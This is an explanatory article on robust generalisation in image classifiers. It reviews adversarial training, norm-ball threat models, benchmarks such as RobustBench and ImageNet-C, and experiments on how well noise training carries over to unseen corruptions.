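# Robust generalisation: why defences built for a known threat model do not give general robustness to noise

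## Noise, adversarial perturbations and threat models

Robust generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to stay accurate under kinds of noise, attack or change in the data that its designers did not specify. Most defences are narrower. Their designers choose one kind of perturbation in advance (a perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer) and train the model to withstand that kind. The resulting model often handles the chosen kind well and others badly. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and the basic terms are easiest to define there.

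### What a test score measures

A neural network that classifies images is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Many results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

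Training begins with random weights. For each batch of labelled images, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It also computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the training images, the designers freeze the weights and measure the clean accuracy, which is the share of held-back test images that the network labels correctly.

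Training and test images are samples from the same probability distribution, so accuracy on 10,000 held-back images is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from that source. It is not evidence of accuracy on images from a different source. Two classifiers with identical test scores can perform very differently on foggy photographs, or on photographs with a faint pattern laid over them, if the test set contains no such images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared classifiers that do well on the test set to a Potemkin village, because they work on natural data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution.

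### Average case and worst case

Random noise, such as the grain from a camera sensor, does not depend on the classifier. To measure its effect, a tester draws noise many times and averages the results. An attacker finds an adversarial perturbation by searching for a change that makes a particular classifier fail, so robustness to these perturbations depends on the worst change available to the attacker.

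*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first showed how differently deep networks can respond to random noise and adversarial perturbations. One of the paper's small networks for reading handwritten digits made no errors under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The same network misread every digit under perturbations computed for it, although those changes averaged only 0.058. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data.

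A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have an average size of *m*, an attacker can raise each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lower each input with a negative weight by the same amount. These changes all push the total in the same direction, moving it by ε·*m*·*n*. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of equal size the total typically moves by about ε·*m*·√*n*. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the deliberate change typically moves the total about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

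Training on random noise is a poor defence against adversarial attacks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Two networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack did about as badly, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. A network trained on attacked images got 17.9% wrong.

Worst-case robustness over a set of changes also guarantees robustness to any random noise that stays within that set, because a random draw can never do more harm than the worst member. However, much ordinary noise falls outside the sets used in adversarial tests. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, moves about three quarters of pixel values by more than 8/255, the most common limit in these tests. Even within one set, there is some trade-off between robustness to random and worst-case perturbations.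 The method in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) improves robustness to random perturbations but slightly lowers accuracy against the worst one.

### Threat models and norms

A threat model specifies what an attacker, or the environment, may do to a model's inputs. It includes the attacker's goal (any error, or one particular error) and knowledge. In the white-box setting the attacker knows the weights, and in the black-box setting the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The threat model also includes the perturbation set, which is the set of changed versions of an input that the defence is meant to withstand. Many papers use "threat model" for the perturbation set alone.

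Nearly all of this work defines the set with a norm, a formula for the size of a change. Consider a patch of four grey pixels with brightness levels 120, 130, 125 and 90, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One change moves every pixel by 8 levels, to 128, 122, 133 and 82. Another raises the first pixel by 16, to 136, and leaves the rest alone. Which change is larger depends on the norm:

| Norm | How to compute it | All four pixels by 8 | One pixel by 16 |
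| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L-infinity (L∞) | largest change to any single value | 8 | 16 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 16 | 16 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 32 | 16 |

A norm ball is the set of all changes whose norm is at most some budget ε. The most common choice is an L∞ ball with a budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. This ball contains the change to all four pixels but not the change to one.

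*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses this L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 alongside an L2 budget of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each budget allows some perturbations that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ budget.

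Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy after an attack has replaced each test image with the most damaging image it can find in that image's perturbation set. The leaderboard also ranks models on common corruptions such as blur and fog. For these, it averages accuracy over corruption types and severities, because nobody is choosing the worst case.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a model on worst-case perturbed inputs that an attack generates during training. Szegedy and colleagues tried it, but their attack was too slow for routine use. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with the fast gradient sign method. This method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights fixed, then moves every pixel value by the full perturbation budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

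That single step turned out to be too weak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that with large budgets a network could learn to handle the narrow range of images that the one-step method produces, and still have no resistance to a more thorough search of the same ball. The defence failed inside its own perturbation set. Their remedy was to write down the goal first and treat any attack as an approximate way of reaching part of it:

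> min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss and Δ the set of permitted changes. The inner part finds the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss on the image. E averages that loss over images and labels from the data distribution, and the outer part finds the weights that minimise this average.

For the inner search Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball. With their CIFAR-10 settings, a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each, one training step runs as follows:

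1. The program takes a batch of labelled images and moves each to a random starting point inside its ball. A pixel at level 120 may go anywhere from 112 to 128; say it starts at 123.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss. If brightening this pixel raises the loss, it goes to 125.
3. It clips any value that has left the permitted range, then repeats the search until it has taken seven steps. The pixel goes to 127, then to 129, which clipping brings back to 128.
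4. With the perturbed images now fixed, the program updates the weights to lower the loss on them, exactly as in ordinary training.

The next time an image comes up, the weights have changed and the search starts again from a new random point. Each step computes seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary step. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

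If the loss were small for every change in Δ, no permitted perturbation could fool the network. Training doesn't guarantee this, because PGD finds a damaging perturbation without proving that it is the worst. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it comes close. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Measured accuracy still depends on the strength of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same perturbation budget.

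Published robust accuracies are upper bounds because, as Croce and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not show that no successful one exists. Computing the exact value is intractable in general. The formula also has no term for anything outside Δ. Training against an L∞ ball does not directly train the network to handle rotated images, fog, or a change of 40 intensity levels in a handful of pixels, so any robustness to these is a by-product.

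Progress on the stated goal has been considerable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of the models on the RobustBench leaderboard, lists a top robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 45.8% in 2017. The accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, some way below what ordinary training achieves. If anything, these figures understate the gain in robustness, since the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a tougher combination of four attacks. But the record dates from 2024, when *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues) raised it from 73.71% by suppressing small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a network with random components, under a different test protocol. RobustBench excludes such networks because randomness can defeat the standard attacks without making the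 model much more robust, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

People would probably label about 90% of the 10,000 attacked images correctly, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). This estimate is rough because it comes from a small group who labelled only the 2,629 images that a leading network had got wrong, assuming they would have got the other 7,371 right.

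### Why small norm balls became the standard

Researchers use norm balls largely because they are convenient. A program can calculate whether a change lies inside the ball, so no human has to judge it. The ball is also easy to search. For L∞, a point that falls outside can be moved back in by clipping each value separately. Laboratories that use the same norm and budget can compare their defences. If the budget is small enough, the correct label almost certainly stays the same, so nobody has to relabel the perturbed images. Few other perturbation sets have all four properties, and the set of all photographs that a person would still call a cat, for example, lacks the first three.

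In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made an early objection that researchers had adopted this convenient threat model without thinking about real attackers. Over fifty defence papers used similar rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or system whose attackers would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who pirates a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers do not mind, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

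They also argued that norms measure human perception poorly. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in every norm, so a small norm ball excludes it. Gilmer and colleagues allowed that norm balls might be worth studying for reasons other than security. Defenders of the practice have not claimed much more. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined classes of attack a stepping stone, and Croce and colleagues considered robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. This view seems right, because a classifier that a 3% change in pixel values can fool is not robust in any useful sense, but resisting such changes shows little else about its robustness.

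Even when the threat model is a norm ball, the choice of budget affects which defence looks best. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested budgets other than the leaderboard's fixed values and found that nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places. They add that available benchmarks do not cover sparse attacks, which heavily alter only a few pixels.

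## What robust generalisation means

"Robust generalisation" has two senses in the literature. In the weaker sense, a defence that works against an attack on the training images also works against the same attack on new images. In the stronger sense, the defence also works against new kinds of perturbation. Robustness to a list of known attacks and proven robustness inside a norm ball are different properties that are easy to confuse with robust generalisation.

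### New images under the same attack

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the phrase in the weaker sense. Its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so the drop came mostly from robustness failing to generalise to new images.

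"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" argues that poor robust generalisation is partly caused by a shortage of data, and proves it for a simple case. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. The noise in each number is large, with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of *d*. Even so, a linear classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights can get 99% of new inputs right, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel in the sum. An L∞ attacker prevents the cancelling by pushing every number in the harmful direction. To withstand changes of up to ε in each number, the learner has to average roughly ε²√*d* examples, and no learning algorithm can succeed with many fewer. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √*d* is about 55.

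The number of extra training examples that robustness requires depends on the data. When the inputs take only two values, rounding each one to the nearer value removes most of the need for extra examples. This may be why robustness came early on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The extra examples don't all need labels either. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) points out that checking whether a prediction stays stable under perturbation doesn't require the right answer. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models extra data widens the gap in test error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers.

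Longer adversarial training can reduce robustness on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% during adversarial training, then fell to 48.6%, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They called this robust overfitting, an effect that is rare in ordinary training. Keeping the weights from the peak matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training algorithms. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that large networks can avoid robust overfitting if the data meet certain conditions, although some gap remains.

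### Known lists of attacks, and proofs

A designer who expects several attacks can defend against all of them together. For an L∞ ball and an L2 ball, the perturbation set becomes the union of the two, and the adversarial training formula applies to it unchanged. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) notes that running a perfect attack program for each set, one after another, gives a perfect attack on the union. The paper also studies learners that start without a description of the perturbation set. These learners still need some access to the set, through an attack program they can query or a real attacker whose successes they can observe.

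A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change inside the ball alters the network's answer, so no stronger search of the ball would succeed. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that the methods that produce such proofs rely on the geometry of the attack they defend against. A certificate for an L∞ ball gives no information about fog or rotation.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separated the two senses of robust generalisation in one equation. Let S be the threat model used in training and T a larger one that the model meets in use:

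> (error under T on new images) − (error under S on training images) = threat-model gap + sample gap

The sample gap is how much the error under S rises from training images to new ones. The threat-model gap is how much the error on new images rises from S to T. Schmidt and colleagues' network had a sample gap of about 53 percentage points. If its error on new images rose from 53% to 90% when the attacker could also add fog, its threat-model gap would be 37 points. More data and early stopping can reduce the sample gap. Robust generalisation in the stronger sense requires a small threat-model gap for a T that nobody described to the designer.

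### The formal definition

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wrote this demand down as part of a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. They define the unforeseen robustness of a classifier f as

> E over (x, y) from D and A from 𝒜 of [ min over x′ in S_A(x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

The symbols mean the following:

- **x, y and D:** x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution that both come from.
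- **A and 𝒜:** A is one adversary, and 𝒜 is a probability distribution over adversaries. One adversary in the benchmark overlays rings like wood grain, and another adds snowflakes.
- **S_A(x):** this is A's perturbation set for the image x, meaning every version x′ that A can produce from it.
- **1{f(x′) = y}:** this equals 1 if the classifier gives x′ the label y, and 0 otherwise. The minimum picks the worst version, so an image earns a 1 only if the classifier is right on the whole set.
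- **E:** this averages the result over images and adversaries.

The adversaries have full access to the model's weights, but the defender may not use any adversary from 𝒜 while building the model. This restriction on the defender is not part of the formula, and it means that whether an attack is "unforeseen" depends on the model. A snow attack is unforeseen for a network trained on L∞ perturbations but not for one trained on snow.

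In the benchmark, 𝒜 is a list of eight equally weighted attacks, each at a fixed strength, and the score is the mean robust accuracy across them. A mean can hide complete failures. A model that scored 80% against four attacks and zero against the other four would average 40%, but a real attacker would choose from the second four. *Position* cites a wider test in which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack.

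The formula also covers random noise. Each random draw of fog or grain gives the adversary a set with one member, so the minimum is taken over a single input and the result is ordinary average accuracy. To cover photographs from a new source, D itself has to change, because they are not altered versions of x.

### Only changes that keep the label

The formula compares the classifier's answer on x′ with y, the label of the original image. This comparison is fair only if y is still the correct label for x′.

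In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) observed that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. They would like a self-driving car to do the same, even if its training images contained no confetti. This demand is clearly reasonable, because confetti doesn't change whether there is a pedestrian in the street, however strange it makes the picture look.

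Whether rotation changes the correct label depends on the object. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a classifier that still answers 6 is stable but wrong, whereas an upside-down cat is still a cat. Similarly, the effect of inverting colours depends on the task. A handwritten digit stays readable, but a red tomato turns cyan, so a classifier that sorts tomatoes by ripeness loses the colour it relies on. If noise is strong enough to erase the object, no label is correct any more, and a classifier that still gives the original one must be guessing or using some trace that people cannot see.

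*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows how wrong the formula's result can be when this condition fails. Suppose the task is to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any digit changes the correct answer, so a perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of zero if the test compares its answers on altered strings with the original labels. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer to compare the classifier's answer for x′ with the true answer for x′, but a tester then has to know the true answer for every altered input.

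The condition also fails in published image tests. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined an MNIST classifier that was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to look like other digits. For 88% of the edits, at least 70% of human raters agreed on a new label. The certified classifier matched the raters on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even when an edit had changed the digit.

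Smaller budgets also caused errors. When automated edits of up to 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, a network adversarially trained with that budget never agreed with the new label, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time. These budgets are far larger than the standard 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people who label CIFAR-10 images, and some defences aim to resist changes of up to 32/255.

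### Who decides the correct label

A program cannot check in general whether a change to an image preserves its label. Tramèr and colleagues considered a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example, so building the measure is as hard as classifying the images. Norm balls avoid this difficulty only because they are kept small enough that the label can be assumed to stay the same.

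Kaufmann and colleagues showed clean and attacked images to human raters, who could mark an image as too corrupted to label, and took a majority vote of four raters per image. The majority chose the correct class for 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. For one attack, which greys the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars, the figure was 80.2%, and raters found a further 16% corrupted or ambiguous. The attacks usually preserved the correct label, but 100% accuracy is not a sensible target.

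Some tasks have correct answers that do not depend on human judgement. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of whether a number is prime. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define, because the photograph may no longer correspond to any real scene. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that small changes keep the label of the clean image, and checked this against what people see when they have no time limit. Human judgement without a time limit seems the best standard available for everyday object recognition, but it would be a poor one in medical imaging, where a biopsy can contradict the radiologist.

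### The objection that general robustness is impossible

A sceptic can argue that the whole notion is confused:

1. Robustness to unnamed perturbations requires correct answers on inputs that the training data say nothing about.
2. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible task. With two classes, that average is 50%.
3. General robustness is therefore impossible unless somebody restricts the perturbations.
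4. Any restriction, including a probability distribution over adversaries, is itself a threat model.
5. So robust generalisation is either impossible or just robustness to a larger threat model.

The no free lunch theorem is correct, but its average gives equal weight to every way of labelling the inputs, and nearly all of these are random. A task in which fog changes the correct label of a random half of cat images to "dog" counts as much as the real one. To test whether real tasks resemble these random ones, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of datasets including CIFAR-10. The real labels compressed well, whereas random labels are almost impossible to compress. Requiring stable answers only under changes that preserve the correct label removes most of the theorem's remaining relevance.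 Still, Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a learner cannot learn and adversarial or shifted inputs on which a trained model fails. Even when real data have structure, a network may not use the structure that survives fog.

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data distribution, no learner can efficiently and robustly learn any non-trivial family of rules, even if the attacker may flip only one digit of the input. Their simplest example uses strings whose first two digits are always equal. The label copies either the first digit or the second, and no amount of training data can reveal which. Either rule scores 100% on ordinary test strings, but once an attacker makes the two digits differ, a learner that chose the wrong rule mislabels the string. This happens even if the attacker may flip only the digit that doesn't affect the label.

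The learner can succeed under certain assumptions about the data. If similar strings have similar probabilities, the two digits will sometimes differ in the training data. Gourdeau and colleagues showed that some simple rules are then learnable, as long as the number of digits the attacker may flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of flips. So the theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every data source, but they don't establish how much robustness is possible on photographs.

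A distribution over adversaries is itself a threat model, and the tester needs one to compute a score. But it is hidden from the designer, like an ordinary test set. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside eleven attacks for tuning so that the eight used for testing could stay hidden. A good result on those eight is evidence about other attacks only to the extent that they resemble the eight, and the evidence weakens as designers tune their methods to the published list.

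### Human vision as an existence proof

Geirhos and colleagues answered the no-free-lunch objection by noting that they were interested only in natural images with distortions, a tiny part of all possible inputs. Their human observers stayed accurate across many kinds of distortion, which shows that a visual system can generalise in this way.

However, people have had training too. They have seen rain, snow, dirty windows and dusk, and evolution exposed their ancestors to the same things. Geirhos and colleagues concede this, but reply that many of the exact manipulations in the experiment, such as scrambling the phases of an image's spatial frequencies, were new to everyone. That is a good reply to the claim that people only remember distortions they have already seen, but it does not show that people would have coped without a lifetime of varied experience. The human case may therefore be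 evidence for broad training as much as for a better kind of visual system.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that fooled ten neural networks at once, then showed the images to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. With changes of up to 32 levels out of 255, people made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean ones or on images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so the loss of image quality alone does not explain the effect. In another test, the images showed neither class. For example, an aeroplane was altered by up to 40 levels to look like a dog to the networks. People picked the attacker's class more often than chance in this test.

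With unlimited time, people generally saw the right object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections may make slow vision robust, or that slow vision may have weaknesses of its own that attacks built on feedforward networks do not expose. Nobody can settle this by running projected gradient descent on a person, because that would require the equivalent of the brain's weights. The test is also partly circular, because an unhurried viewer's judgement defines the correct label for an altered image. Photographs with random noise avoid that problem because their labels come from the clean originals, and people do mislabel them. Human vision is therefore good evidence that broad robustness to random distortions is achievable, but much weaker evidence that any system can resist the worst perturbation an informed attacker could find.

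## Tests on kinds of noise absent from training

People cope with many distortions they have never seen. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to do the same by training on distorted images, and found that it could not. Later experiments with milder noise showed that training on one kind of noise helps against some other corruptions, mostly those that resemble it, but makes the network worse on some others.

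### People and networks on the same images

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can name. To ask people and networks the same question, Geirhos and colleagues merged a subset of the classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. A network's answer was the category whose original classes had the highest total probability. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, and together they produced 82,880 trials.

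Each experiment applied one distortion to the pictures. Some distortions were mild, such as removing the colour or swapping each colour for its opposite. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, kept only its fine detail, rotated it, warped it or added uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Three networks with ordinary ImageNet training did about as well as people on the colour changes. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better under noise, blur and rotation. The networks also made different errors from people. Under strong uniform noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every picture, while people spread their answers over all the categories.

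### Leaving one kind of noise out

Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of a standard network design, ResNet-50, from random weights on distorted pictures. A network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion, usually by a large margin, so the design could cope with heavy noise. But this skill did not carry over to other distortions. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

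Training a network on uniform noise and one other distortion gave somewhat better results, including on a few distortions it had not been trained on. But these networks also trained for twice as long, and a network trained for equally long on uniform noise alone also improved, so the longer training may account for most of the gain.

In their most demanding test, Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on every distortion but one. Each network reached high accuracy on the eight distortions in its training set. On the missing one, which was uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper noise for the other, accuracy stayed between 11% and 14%. Guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained specifically on the missing noise gets more than 70%. Each network's training set included the noise missing from the other's, so training on a similar kind of noise helped little. They concluded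 that training on distorted images may not be enough by itself, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

The noise in these experiments was very strong. Before adding it, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, so that pixel values spanned at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the middle settings changed each pixel's value by up to 0.35 in either direction, a standard deviation of about 0.2. Noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.67 to obscure a full-contrast picture equally badly. At the strongest setting, 44% of pixels became pure black or pure white.

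### Training on noise that helps elsewhere

Most later work uses ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as lower contrast and JPEG compression). The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38. Designers are not supposed to train models on these corruptions.

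Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. They tried several noise strengths, and a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

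Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions, so the fairer score leaves out the noise group. On the remaining corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. It rose by 9 points on JPEG compression and by 11 on glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, but fell by about 2 on fog. The training helped with corruptions outside the training set, but the gain closes only about a seventh of the gap to clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues also picked the noise strength by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, which probably inflates the result a little.

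They did slightly better with noise generated by a second, small network. They trained this generator to find the distribution of pixel noise that most impaired the classifier, while training the classifier to withstand it. Accuracy with the noise group excluded reached 47.7%. Another version of the generator could vary neighbouring pixels together, producing small blotches instead of single dots. The classifier trained with it gained 3 points on snow, which the blotches resemble, but its average was no higher.

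Geirhos and colleagues found almost no improvement, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the strength of the noise. Rusak and colleagues also trained differently, starting from a network that could already recognise objects and continuing to show it clean pictures. Their results were worse when they trained on noise starting from random weights. The tests also differ in sensitivity. A small improvement is invisible when the test noise is so strong that a network not trained on noise can only guess, but it adds a few points to an average over five severities, some of them mild. Noise strength is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed because neither team repeated the other's experiment with only the strength changed.

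An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that, at ordinary benchmark strengths, training on a close relative of a corruption helps a great deal. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) repeated the all-but-one test at these strengths, training a network on every corruption except the one used to test it. Accuracy on impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise, was 54% for an ordinary network and 90% for one trained on the other corruptions. Accuracy improved for 12 of the 13 corruptions tested and fell by about one point for the other, brightness.

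### Whether the help goes only to similar corruptions

If training on Gaussian noise helps a network handle JPEG-compressed pictures, the network may have learned something general, or the two distortions may alter pictures in similar ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They studied data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training pictures.

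In a small initial experiment, several CIFAR-10 networks each trained with one basic type of alteration, and none of them saw motion blur. Networks trained on geometric changes such as shifts did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while colour changes gave no benefit. The training recipe overlays several altered copies of each picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like a blurred photograph. Training images can therefore resemble a test corruption even when that corruption is excluded from training.

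To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. They fed it a picture before and after an alteration, recorded the change in the layer's values, and averaged that change over 100 pictures. This gives every alteration a position *f* in the layer's space. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

> min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

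Here A is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme, and E[f(c)] is the average position of the corruption over many random draws. The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. When the training data mixed impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

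Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 training schemes that can be made by combining nine basic image alterations. The distance between the altered training images and the corrupted test images predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.6. It did not predict the error well for brightness.

They then built a new test from the ten corruptions, out of 30 new ones, that lay farthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. These included sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They adjusted the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives the reduction in error compared with that network, in percentage points.

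| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Generated noise with small blotches (Rusak and colleagues) | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of alterations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix (chains of alterations, blended) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
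| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage, and Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it. Two of the ten new corruptions account for much of the advantage that remained. Without them, Patch Gaussian's error is 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Methods that use a broad mix of alterations kept more, and the strongest combination kept over half its gain. So the benefit extends beyond similar corruptions, but an ImageNet-C score can greatly overstate how much a method would help on corruptions outside that benchmark.

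Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design. These networks did about as well on the new corruptions as on the old ones, so the new corruptions are not harder in general.

Similarity between corruptions here depends on a network's internal features, not on human judgement. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much the same to people, yet in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, training a network on either one did not prepare it for the other. A designer therefore cannot tell by eye which new corruptions a training scheme will cover. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some corruption types for a final test, as machine learning does with data. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, a tiny sample of the corruptions that could affect a camera's images.

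### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues proposed that frequency explains why accuracy improves on some corruptions and falls on others. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shift from a bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies and so has a larger share at high ones. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low frequencies.

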